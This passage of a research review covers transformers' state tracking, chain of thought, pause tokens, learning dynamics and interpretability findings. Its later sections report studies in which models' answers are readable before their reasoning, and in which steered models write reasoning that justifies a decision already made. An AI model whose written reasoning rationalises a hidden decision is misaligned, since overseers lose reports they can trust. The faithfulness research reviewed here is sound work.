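| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | Hard attention, and layer normalization without the small constant that keeps it stable |
| Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026 | 4 | None of the above |

The four-layer version uses ordinary softmax and works when each position attends only to earlier ones, as in current language models. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that one layer is not enough for parity. The average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows at most like √n, up to logarithmic factors, while parity's average sensitivity is n. This limit does not apply to Liu and colleagues' one-layer solution because its weights may change with the length of the sequence.

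Averaging therefore explains the disagreement about parity. The linear bound holds for hard attention even with unlimited precision, so precision can't explain it. But averaging needs some precision, because the averages for k and k + 1 flips differ by only 1/n.

Averaging attention describes trained transformers better at moderate lengths, since the networks that Liu and colleagues trained on 100 updates appeared to count flips. Hard attention better predicts how transformers behave on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues found that transformers consistently failed without written steps, even though their softmax attention could average. They also point out that interpretability studies often find heads that focus on a few positions. The four-layer construction makes it hard to blame these failures on what softmax attention can represent, so learning is the likelier obstacle. Amiri and colleagues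 leave open whether another model of transformers allows traces shorter than linear that training can find.

For the five cups, which are not soluble, averaging doesn't remove the need for written steps.

### Filler tokens

Replacing a row of states with a row of dots tests whether the number of tokens is all that matters. Researchers call such tokens filler or pause tokens. London and Kanade (2025) review the early experiments in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots when testing a model, and its performance fell. Goyal and colleagues pretrained a model to use up to 50 pause tokens before it answered, which improved its scores on common-sense questions and grade-school arithmetic. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found a similar benefit on simple mathematical tasks in 2024. They suggested that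 filler helps with questions containing several nested conditions of the form "for every" and "there is".

Dots help because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. London and Kanade show how to use these positions to simulate a circuit, with one token for each gate and one for each wire. In one layer, the wire tokens copy values from the gates that feed them, and in the next, the gate tokens combine those values. Two transformer layers therefore simulate one level of the circuit, however many gates it contains.

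But dots don't make the computation deeper. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. The model could process all the dots in parallel, and every chain of operations would still end at the last layer. For a thousand gates in a row, London and Kanade's transformer would need two thousand layers, while Li and colleagues' needs only two because it writes down the output of each gate.

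London and Kanade prove that transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomially many pause tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. With constant precision, the class is AC0, and transformers without pause tokens can't solve every problem in it. They also prove that for any fixed depth, some greater depth solves more problems, even if both networks can use polynomially many pause tokens. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) reaches the same TC0 result, answering a question that Pfau and colleagues had left open. It also shows that padding becomes much more powerful when combined with looping, which lets depth grow with the input. Unless TC0 equals NC1, polynomially many pause tokens are not enough for a fixed-depth transformer to track the five cups at every length.

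Amiri and colleagues prove that, under hard attention, no polynomial number of dots can replace written states even for parity, the light-switch problem. Their construction uses one dot for each possible input, and each dot checks whether the actual input matches its own. For 500 bits, that takes about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ dots, compared with 500 written parities.

Experiments on parity have given mixed results. London and Kanade report that two-layer transformers learned it with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. One likely reason is that a token placed after the input can attend to all of it, while most input positions can attend to only part. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, adding dots did not help training succeed on longer inputs, even when there were many more dots than input bits. Both experiments used softmax attention, so the hard-attention theorem does not resolve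 the disagreement.

### What each written state costs

A trace's length depends on both the number of steps and the number of tokens needed to write each state, which may be large. One example in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* has four variables and a temporary one for swapping. They start at a = 8, b = 11, c = 10, d = 59 and TMP = 81, and eight assignments follow.

| Assignment | Full state (a, b, c, d, TMP) | Change only |
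|---|---|---|
| TMP ← b | 8, 11, 10, 59, 11 | TMP = 11 |
| a ← 38 | 38, 11, 10, 59, 11 | a = 38 |
| TMP ← a | 38, 11, 10, 59, 38 | TMP = 38 |
| a ← c | 10, 11, 10, 59, 38 | a = 10 |
| c ← TMP | 10, 11, 38, 59, 38 | c = 38 |
| TMP ← d | 10, 11, 38, 59, 59 | TMP = 59 |
| d ← b | 10, 11, 38, 11, 59 | d = 11 |
| b ← TMP | 10, 59, 38, 11, 59 | b = 59 |

Writing the full state after each assignment takes 40 values here, while writing only the changes takes 8. The longest sequences in the benchmark have 64,000 assignments. With five variables, full states would take 320,000 values and changes would take 64,000, or 128,000 tokens if each value and each variable name is one token.

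The shorter notation makes each step harder because the model must search a trace of changes, whereas full states give it every current value in the last line. For the last assignment, b ← TMP, the trace contains three values of TMP, and only the most recent one is right. For d ← b, the trace contains no value of b, so the model has to go back to the start of the program.

Amiri and colleagues' version of the Turing machine construction does this search with one attention head. Let N be at least the number of positions in the text. Each earlier entry gets 3N points if it concerns the right location and 2N points if it records a write, plus its position number. Suppose N is 100 and the model is looking for TMP. The three entries for TMP, at positions 1, 3 and 6, score 501, 503 and 506. The entry d = 11, at position 7, is more recent but scores only 207 because it concerns a different variable.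 The head therefore copies 59 from position 6.

This works less well over 64,000 steps. The winning scores then exceed 300,000, while the scores for two consecutive writes to the same variable differ by only 1. Standard 16-bit formats can't represent such a small difference between such large numbers. A model could find the latest write in another way, but it would still have to pick one entry out of thousands with the same name.

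A compromise is to write changes most of the time and the full state occasionally.

| Notation for 64,000 assignments | Values written | What the model must do at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Full state every time | 320,000 | Read the last state and apply one assignment |
| Changes only | 64,000 | Find the latest write anywhere in the text |
| Changes, with a full state every 100 assignments | 67,200 | Find the latest write among the last 100 assignments |
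| Full state every eight assignments | 40,000 | Combine eight assignments between written states |

The last option is the shortest, but needs the most layers.

### Erasing old steps

To continue tracking the cups, a model needs to keep only the last ordering it wrote and its place in the list of swaps, which is much less than a trace of thousands of orderings.

A model that erases old states must also record how many swaps it has applied. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model finds the next swap by counting the states it has already written. If it erased everything except CBADE after the third swap, the count would start again, and the model would apply the first swap instead of the fourth. A note such as "after swap 3: CBADE" solves this, and even for 64,000 swaps the number has at most five digits. If a trace records only changes, the model has to write out the full state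 before erasing it, because the latest write to some variable may be very old.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) presents Delethink, a reinforcement learning method that trains models to work this way. The model reasons in fixed-size chunks. At the end of each chunk, the system clears the context and starts a new one with the original question and a short piece of text from the end of the previous chunk. Because nothing else carries over, the model learns to write what it needs into that piece. Total computation then grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning, and memory use stays constant, whereas in an ordinary chain the model must attend to a longer text for each new token. *The Markovian Thinker* suggests that future models could in principle reason for millions of tokens like this.

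Long tracking tasks gain less from chunking than the general claim suggests, because the question contains all the updates and the system keeps it in every chunk. If each update and each written value takes one token, a task with 64,000 updates and 320,000 written values has an average context of 224,000 tokens with an ordinary chain. Chunks of 8,000 tokens would reduce this to about 68,000, roughly a third. For a 200-token mathematics problem with an equally long chain, they would reduce it from about 160,000 to 4,200. To get a similar reduction on the cup task, the system would also have to drop the swaps that the model has already applied.

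How many intermediate results a model must keep depends on the task. To evaluate (6 + 2) · (4 − 5), it must keep the 8 while it works out the second bracket, and more deeply nested expressions require it to keep more results at once. In *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) study questions whose parts form a tree, as they do in this expression. They prove that a trace of about n tokens is enough for a question with n parts, but that about log n tokens are not enough unless TC0 equals NC1.

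Their results on recurrent networks suggest how much of such a trace a model could erase. If the parts of the question arrive in a suitable order, memory that grows like log n is enough. If they arrive in the worst order, memory must grow in proportion to n, because the network must store parts it can't yet combine. A model that erases its trace but can reread the question may need less memory, since it can look those parts up again.

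## What trained models learn and what stays inside them

The constructions for written states, and the bounds on how many a model needs, describe networks that could exist, but developers get their networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error on the training examples. Most of the theory on whether gradient descent finds the step-by-step rule concerns parity.

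### Why direct answers are hard to learn

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyzes a harder version of the light switch problem. The input has d bits, but the answer is the parity of only k of them, and the model must learn from examples which k matter. In the largest experiment, d is 64 and k is 32, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of bits.

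On random inputs, the parities of two different sets are completely uncorrelated, so a nearly correct guess at the set predicts the answer no better than a completely wrong one. The gradient also carries very little information about which set is right. Let y be the right answer, written as 1 or −1, and let g be the rate at which the model's output changes when training adjusts one weight. In the gradient of the average squared error, only the correlation between y and g depends on which set is right. Because the candidate parities are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with g can't add up to more than the average of g². With 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates, a typical correlation is therefore less than a billionth of the size of g, and tiny errors in the gradient are enough to hide it.

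Earlier researchers had proved such a result for unlimited data, and Kim and Suzuki extend it to a finite set of examples. The theorem applies to methods that use only a slightly inaccurate gradient, averaged over the examples. It assumes that an adversary can choose the inaccuracies, so it doesn't prove that ordinary rounding errors would always make training fail. It also doesn't cover methods that compare examples with one another, such as Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving simultaneous equations, which finds the right set from about d examples.

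If it is already known that every bit matters, as with the ordinary light switch, there is only one candidate, so this counting argument doesn't apply. The difficulty then comes from the very sharp minimum that Hahn and Rofin described.

### What supervised steps change

In Kim and Suzuki's setup, the model's written steps form a tree. With eight relevant bits, the model first writes the parity of each of four pairs, then combines those four results into two, and those two into one, for seven steps in all. Each step depends on only two earlier tokens. With 64 input bits, 32 of them relevant, even the last step has fewer than 4,400 possible pairs. The right pair predicts the step perfectly, and the others are almost no help. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn which tokens to attend to in a single large gradient update. The proof assumes teacher forcing, a training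 method in which the model receives the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one.

Without teacher forcing, an early mistake corrupts every later step that uses it. Kim and Suzuki address this with a filter that blanks out each level of the tree until the level below produces informative values. The table shows their results for one-layer models trained on 100,000 examples with 32 relevant bits.

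| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | No better than guessing, even with more layers |
| Model builds on its own steps, and training corrects each one | Steps improved, but the final answer stayed at guessing level |
| Model receives the correct earlier steps | Solved |
| Model builds on its own steps, with the filter | Solved, one level at a time |

The second row shows that supervising the steps is not always enough, because the last step is useless until all the earlier levels are right. The comparison also favors written steps because the correct steps show the learner which bits belong together, which the final answer doesn't reveal. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from dividing up the computation.

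In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) study running parities, which are closer to a trace of cup orderings. The model must decide whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of b's. At each step, it compares the last letter of its trace with the next letter of the input and writes a if they match and b if they differ. For the input abb, the trace starts with the first letter, a. The next letter, b, differs from a, so the model writes b. The final letter of the input matches that b, so the model writes a, which means that the number of b's is even.

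The proof divides the training of a one-layer transformer into two phases. In the first, the attention weights grow quickly until the two letters to compare stand out. Then the attention weights hardly change, while the output layer slowly increases the margin between right and wrong answers.

But when Huang, Liang and Yang trained on the correct steps alone, the gradient vanished. They fixed this by also training the model on a simpler task, which was to decide whether the first and last letters of a string match. A model trained only on that task could find the parity even without training on traces. After each comparison, a program appended the model's answer to the string and deleted the first letter, so the two letters to compare were always at the ends. The experiments used inputs of only four letters, so they provide little evidence about long chains.

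A third approach compares how well direct answers and written steps should generalize to new examples. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use the degree of a function, which is the largest number of bits that any of its parity components combines. The parity of T bits has degree T, while each written step has degree 2. They build a transformer by hand for functions of a given degree and show that the sharpness of its minimum grows at most as the cube of the degree. For 100 bits, the upper limit on sharpness is about 125,000 times as high for a direct answer as for a single written step. Their bound on the error at length T grows exponentially for direct answers but linearly with written steps, where it adds up the chances of error at each step.

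These are upper limits on the error, so the error itself may be low even where the limit is high. They also assume an idealized learner that finds a solution at least as flat as the hand-built one, with weights at least as small. Lintilhac and Shaikh checked this assumption on trained networks, whose solutions were flatter and smaller by about a factor of 100. But they only checked functions of degree 5 or lower, because they couldn't get training to converge at higher degrees.

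### Learning from short chains

Parity has only two states, and all of its updates commute. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can also learn tasks as hard as the five cups, and they calculate how far the learned rule extends beyond the training lengths.

The tasks use named variables. The input might be "x₁ = flip(x₀), x₂ = keep(x₁)" with the starting value "x₀ = heads", and the trace continues with "x₁ = tails, x₂ = tails". To write each line, a one-layer transformer has to find the next update and the current value, then apply the update to the value. Training teaches these skills in two stages. In the first, the problems have a single update, so there is nothing irrelevant to attend to, and the feed-forward network learns the result of every update on every value. In the second,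 the problems have two updates, and the attention layer learns to find the right one. It can do this by name because the variable in the latest line of the trace also appears on the right-hand side of the next update.

As the chain gets longer, the feed-forward network's job stays the same, but the attention layer's job gets harder because each additional unneeded update takes a little of the attention weight. The length of chain the model can handle therefore depends on how strongly training has concentrated attention on the right update, which in turn depends on the algebra of the task.

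The easy case is a dial, where exactly one rotation leads from any position to any other. To predict the next value correctly, the model has to attend to the right update, so training concentrates attention sharply. After training on chains of one and two updates, the model can handle chains whose length grows as a fixed power, less than 1, of the vocabulary size.

Following one cup while someone reorders a row of five is the hard case. Of the 120 possible reorderings, 24 move a cup from position 1 to position 2. In a random list of 100 reorderings, about 20 would therefore give the right next position. Attending to any of them produces a correct answer, so training does little to separate them and attention stays spread out. In this case, the theorem guarantees only that the model can handle chains twice as long as those in training.

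Doubling can be repeated, though. Huang, Wen and colleagues had the model write traces for longer problems, trained it on those traces, then doubled the length again. Going from 2 updates to 1,024 takes nine doublings. In their experiments, a model trained on short chains was almost perfect on much longer ones when tracking a six-position dial, but not when tracking reorderings of five objects. After several rounds of self-training, it did about as well on the reorderings as on the dial.

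The attention is diffuse because the trace gives the position of only one cup. If the trace gives the whole row, only one reordering turns ABCDE into BACDE. The definition of the easy case includes this format. Writing the whole row takes more tokens, but it should make the right update easier to identify.

The proof simplifies a great deal. The network has one layer, trains in separate stages, and keeps most of its attention weights fixed at zero. The proof measures accuracy one step at a time, with all earlier steps correct. Most importantly, each update names the variable it applies to, whereas a plain list of swaps has no such name for the model to search for. Theory gives even less reason to expect models that answer directly to handle longer inputs. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the class of problems on which researchers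 expect transformers to generalize to longer inputs excludes even some aperiodic tasks.

### Sixty states and nine kinds of model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the step-by-step rule inside trained networks. They used Merrill and colleagues' three groups with 60 elements: the dial (Z60), A4 × Z5 and A5. Their main model resembled GPT-2 and wrote every intermediate state. They compared it with eight alternatives of the same depth and width:

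- two recurrent networks, a simple RNN and an LSTM;
- two state-space models, S4 and Mamba, which are recurrent designs that allow parallel training;
- a plain transformer;
- a transformer with pause tokens;
- a looped transformer and a recurrent transformer.

All the comparison models except the pause-token model gave a state at every input position instead of writing a trace after the input. They therefore learned from the same intermediate states as the main model, as in Li and colleagues' "hint" condition, but could not read back their own written states. An answer counted as correct only if every state in the sequence was right.

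The RNN, the LSTM and the transformer with written states learned A5 at all the lengths tested. The plain transformer and the state-space models failed as the sequences grew. Pause tokens, loops and recurrence in the transformer postponed the failure to longer sequences but didn't prevent it. The models whose direct answers stay within TC0 also failed on long sequences of A4 × Z5. Since that problem is in TC0 too, the obstacle there was learning.

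Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model with written states had found a shortcut based on the input alone, like the flip-counting that Liu and colleagues suspected. They divided the updates into subsets, trained the model on sequences that each used updates from only one subset, and tested it on sequences that mixed subsets. For A5, one subset held the 20 reorderings that move three objects in a cycle, as when ABCDE becomes BCADE. Another held the 24 that move all five in a cycle, and a third held the remaining 16. They split the dial's rotations into those below 30 and those of 30 or more, and grouped the A4 × Z5 updates by how many repetitions return the system to its starting state. Each subset can generate the whole group, so the model still encountered every state in training.

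The transformer with written states handled the mixed sequences perfectly in all three groups, and the LSTM failed. This rules out shortcuts that depend on patterns found only in unmixed inputs, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts remain possible. The comparison with the LSTM is also not quite even, because updates and states use the same 60 symbols. The transformer's traces therefore exposed it to symbols from every subset next to each other, while the LSTM never received its own outputs as input.

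### Where the transition happens

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to see how the network for A5 finds the next state. They replaced each component's activations, one component at a time, with values from a run that led to a different state.

Zhang and colleagues found that feed-forward networks (MLPs) in the same two places mattered most at every step. The MLP in the first layer, at the position of the current update, puts the update into a form that later layers can use. The other important MLPs are in the last layers, at the position of the last written state. The final one, MLP11 (numbering starts at 0), supplied 72% of the increase in the score of the correct next state.

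Replacing a single attention head had little effect, but attention still has to bring the update to the position where the transition happens. Some heads copied it there directly. On longer inputs, the model also collected information about the whole list of updates at the marker between the input and the trace, and read it from there. The two routes depended on each other. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route, a probe's accuracy at finding the current update in the later layers fell from over 90% to almost zero. They suggest that the model needs the direct route to pick out the right update from the mixture stored at the marker.

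They next examined individual neurons in the late MLPs. With 60 updates and 60 previous states, there are 3,600 possible pairs, and each next state results from 60 of them. For each neuron, they took the 60 pairs for which it contributed most to the correct answer and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. This let them assign 90.0% of the neurons in MLP11 to a state, 79.6% in MLP10 and 38.7% in MLP9.

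A neuron needed to match only 12 of the 60 pairs to be assigned to a state. Random choice would match about one pair for any given state, so the pattern is real, but many of these neurons may respond to their state only some of the time. About 15.5% of the neurons in MLP11 matched all 60 pairs.

A true automaton treats two histories alike if they end in the same state and differently if they don't. Zhang and colleagues turn this into two measures. If N and N′ are the sets of neurons that two prompts activate, then

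compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, for prompts that lead to the same state

distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, for prompts that lead to different states

If two prompts each activate four neurons and share three, the overlap is 3 out of 5. The compression is 0.6 if the prompts lead to the same state, and the distinction is 0.4 if they lead to different states. In the trained model, both measures averaged close to 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues found similar results for the other two groups and for a larger GPT-2 model, and concluded that the network had recovered the automaton.

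One of their results fits that description less well. At a typical step, about 80% of the most active neurons in MLP11 were assigned to the correct state, but these were only about a quarter of all the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues infer that different steps activate different neurons for the same state. An automaton applies the same rule at every step, so the network may have learned something that depends more on position in the sequence.

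### Skipped steps, false states and longer inputs

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on traces from which they had randomly deleted some intermediate states. At the last written position, probes could read the next three states, and the later ones appeared in deeper layers. Suppressing the first of these states made the second unreadable, so the model seems to apply the updates one after another in successive layers instead of combining them first as a scan would.

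In another test, they put a false state into the trace and measured how often the model predicted the true next state. False states earlier in the trace made almost no difference, but a false last state reduced accuracy to 1.7%. In a group, the same update never takes two different states to the same result, so a model that applied the rule correctly to a false state would never write the true next state. The drop is what we would expect if the model relied on the latest state and ignored the older ones.

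Training on traces with a false last state raised accuracy on such traces to 89.6%. The model appears to recover the true state from its internal values at the position just before the false state, where it had already computed the correct next state. Blocking the final layer's access to that position made the correct answer almost unreadable. Without the training on false states, blocking the same position made little difference.

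Changes to the training data didn't solve the models' problem with longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 20 updates and tested them on slightly longer ones. They removed the position encodings for this test because earlier research had found that this helps transformers with longer inputs.

| Number of updates | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
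| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer with written states | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |

These results limit the paper's claim that a transformer with written states can track state changes over sequences of "arbitrary" length. In the main comparison, the transformer learned sequences 100 times as long as its number of layers, far beyond what one update per layer would allow, but it had trained on sequences of that length. Training can succeed at many lengths, but the table shows that a model trained at one length may fail on inputs only 20% longer.

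In the failing runs, the model activated the wrong neurons more often at steps beyond the longest it had seen in training. The transition rule needs only the last state and the current update, and neither becomes more complicated with length, so the rule may not be what fails. Huang, Wen and colleagues' theory suggests that the problem is attention, which has to find the right update in a longer list. Zhang and colleagues' updates have no names to match, so the model must keep its place some other way. Neither a failing rule nor failing attention explains why the neurons sometimes recovered in the last few steps of a run that was slightly too long. Zhang and colleagues doubt that wrong neurons are the main cause of the failures.

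For a model like this, a trace of orderings records the state after every swap but leaves out three operations. The model has to find its place in the list of swaps, read the last ordering, and apply one swap to it. A reader can reconstruct the reading and the swapping from the trace and the input. An error in finding the place is the only sign of that operation, and the trace may then show an ordering that follows from the wrong swap.

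It is unclear how much of this applies to large pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues studied only GPT-2-like networks on artificial groups, and left models such as Llama for future research. In their experiments, each state is a single token and the training data sets the format. A large model may instead spread a state over many words and mix it with comments and corrections. Tang and colleagues' box experiments also show that pretrained models sometimes use crude rules that happen to work on most examples.

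### Written states as program variables

The written states in these results can be described as variables in a program. In Huang, Wen and colleagues' tasks they are literally variables, since each line of the trace assigns a value to a name. If a token works as a variable, later steps should use its value, and if someone changes that value, later steps should use the new one.

The states in Zhang and colleagues' first model seem to meet both conditions, although the test measured only how often the model predicted the true next state. The evidence would be stronger if, after a written state was replaced with a false one, the model wrote exactly the state that follows from the false one. For example, if someone changed BCADE to BACDE and the next step swapped positions 1 and 2, the model should write ABCDE.

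After the model was trained on false states, the last written state no longer worked like a variable in a program. The model usually overrode a false value with the one it had computed itself, whereas a program would use the assigned value. The trace still mattered, because the model had computed its value from an earlier written state, but the latest token was now closer to a record that the model could check. Whether a written state works as a variable therefore depends on how the model was trained, so a test on one model can't show whether it does in others.

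### Answers readable before the reasoning begins

The strongest challenge to the idea that models use their traces comes from probes that find the answer before the model has written anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes such a probe for yes-or-no questions. It takes the internal values at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. For each layer, it averages these values over the training questions that the model goes on to answer "yes" and over those it goes on to answer "no", and subtracts one average from the other:

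w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between w and the internal values at the colon. If questions whose final answer is "yes" reliably score higher than questions whose final answer is "no", the probe can predict the answer from values the model computed before it reasoned. The order of the two options varies at random, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting a preference for option A.

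*MicroLens* (2026) examines Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model, using two "lenses", tools that turn the internal values at any layer and position into a ranking of words. One question required the model to work out which country a celebrity came from and then name its capital. At the question mark, "Canberra" ranked first from layer 25 on with one lens and from layer 27 on with the other. The model wrote "Australia" only later, in its reasoning. It could evidently do both steps in a single pass.

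A probe can find an answer in a model's internal values even if that answer doesn't influence what the model does next, so some researchers also change those values. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A simple probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model produced its first token of reasoning. Pushing the internal values toward the opposite decision changed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new choice instead of resisting it. These results are much better evidence than a probe alone that the early signal affects the decision, although the wide range shows that its influence varies.

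Probes can also pick up what a model is about to write, even if it hasn't decided on a final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates these signals from signals about the final answer. The difference matters most in the middle of a trace. If a model is about to write CBADE as its next state, a probe for CBADE may succeed whether or not the model has worked out the final order.

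None of these examples involves a long chain of updates. Choosing whether to use a tool may need no calculation, and finding a capital takes two facts already stored in the model. When there are only two possible answers, a probe can also do better than chance by detecting a bias in the question. Five cups can end up in 120 different orders, so a guess would be right less than 1% of the time, and each additional swap makes the problem longer without making the answer easier to guess.

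A useful experiment would run the same probe on lists of 3, 10, 30 and 100 swaps before the model writes its trace. If the final order is readable on the short lists but not the long ones, the model probably relies on the written states to track changes that its layers can't track alone. Zhang and colleagues' test with skipped steps comes closest to this so far. Even in a model that had learned to jump ahead, only the next three states were readable. That is enough to finish a problem of three updates before writing anything, but not one of 20.

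## Whether the gain depends on accurate and current steps

Another test of whether a model relies on its written states is to falsify one and check the answer. Suppose a light switch is initially off, and a list of ones and zeros records whether someone flipped it at each step. A model writes the running parity, gets the third value wrong, and then follows the rule correctly.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
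|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity after an error at step 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The switch ends up on, but the model answers that it is off.

### How long an error lasts

The error lasts because flips and swaps are reversible, and a reversible update never takes two different states to the same result. A wrong state therefore stays wrong through any number of correctly applied flips or swaps. Suppose a model tracking the cups writes BCAED instead of BCADE. Swapping positions 1 and 2 then gives CBAED instead of CBADE, and D and E remain exchanged in every later row. The model would still answer questions about A, B or C correctly, so a test that covers only one cup can miss the error.

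A second error always cancels the first with the switch, because the switch has only two states. With five cups, a second error could produce any of the 119 orderings that don't follow from the last written one, and only one of these is the true ordering.

An update that overwrites the state removes any earlier error. If the fourth update were "turn the light on" instead of a flip, the next state would be 1 regardless of what the model had written after the third update. A program that sets x to 4 after the model has lost track of x has the same effect. Adding to a counter carries an error forward, as flipping the light does, because adding 5 to a wrong value gives another wrong value.

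The model can also repair the error itself, for example by rereading the first three inputs, counting two flips and finding that the third parity should be 0. This works only if the inputs are still in the context and the model can redo the earlier work, inside its layers or in writing.

A correct answer after a false step therefore doesn't show whether the model used the trace. A later update may have erased the error, the question may not have depended on it, the model may have corrected it, or the model may never have used the trace. A wrong answer that follows from the false step is much clearer evidence that the model used the trace.

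Errors persist in long runs. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computes an MD5 hash, a standard checksum, through a long sequence of tool calls, each dependent on the last. Every MD5 step is reversible. Each failed run had a single original error that spread to everything after it, and the researchers confirmed this by injecting errors. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a running sum but can look back only a limited distance. In one run of 64 steps, it made 19 errors because a value it needed was out of reach and inherited another 26 from earlier wrong results. It made no separate arithmetic errors.

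### Cutting traces short and inserting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used interventions of this kind to test a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. One question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own one and 24% of those own four or more. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the rewritten step changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

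The trace's effect varied widely between tasks. On algebra problems, having the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On easy school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and accuracy was 96% with or without it. A model can also depend on its trace and benefit little, as on questions from a logic exam, where dependence was second strongest but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks.

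In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a similar test on three newer, smaller models. They took traces that had led to correct answers, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) |
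|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed false steps more often on the kinds of questions they found harder. The DeepSeek model, which was trained in reasoning, followed them less often. When a model didn't follow a false step, it either ignored or corrected it, but Jia and Mu could not reliably tell which. The share counted as ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they instructed the model that judged the traces.

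In tracking shuffled objects, one of the hard tasks, Gemma reached a wrong answer in only 18.5% of cases. This is weak evidence that the model hardly used its written states, because the inserted steps were sentences such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer, not false arrangements of the objects. In multistep arithmetic, sentences of that kind led to wrong answers in 18.6% of cases, while changed numbers did so in 64.5%. A false arrangement might likewise lead to wrong answers more often than a false assertion, although changed numbers did so slightly less often than sentences when the task was to count objects. The shuffling questions also involve few swaps and ask about only one object, so the model can easily work them out again.

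Researchers disagree about whether early or late errors do more harm. Jia and Mu found that 33.5% of answers were wrong when the change came a quarter of the way through the trace, compared with 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports a substantial loss of accuracy when reasoning models start from a slightly altered first step. But in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the last of four steps cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for one in the second step. The last step usually contains the answer, so a model that copies it cannot recover, whereas Jia and Mu's latest changes were followed by more steps. In a chain of swaps, an uncorrected error reaches the end wherever it occurs, so its position affects only how many steps the model has left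 to correct it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested whether a model continues exactly as a false value requires. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplications, replaced one intermediate number, and compared the model's result with what a program would compute from the false number. In one example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was working out 8493 × 7. The model then wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which matched the program's result. The earlier tests, including Zhang and colleagues' experiments with false states, did not make this comparison.

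The model did not always use the changed number. When it multiplied by 1, it often copied the other number and ignored the carry, so a false carry had no effect on the result. Interventions succeeded more often in a second task, finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Each cell's value is its own number plus the larger of the values above it and to its left. If these two values are 7 and 12, changing the 7 to 9 has no effect, but changing it to 20 does. An error in this task can therefore disappear without being overwritten or repaired.

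*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer despite an error inserted into their reasoning. One version of the test hides the question, leaving the model with only the corrupted trace. The model then can't recover by going back to the question, but it still can if it is able to find and repair the error within the trace.

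### Files with changing locks

In these tests, the question stays the same while the model reasons. But an agent, a model that issues commands and reads the results, may work in an environment that changes, so a note that was accurate when the agent wrote it can become wrong. Mouseli and Moayedi study this situation in *Computation, Not Memory*.

Their agent works in a file system with three log files and a report. Each file is locked or unlocked and sits in either the current logs folder or the archive folder. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It has eight turns and issues one command per turn.

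The first message shows whether each file is locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The system reports which file was toggled but not whether it is now locked. If a log file starts locked and the job toggles it twice, it is locked again. A simple program can therefore use the messages to work out which files are locked. The agent can also use a turn to check a file, which removes any error about it, as an overwrite would.

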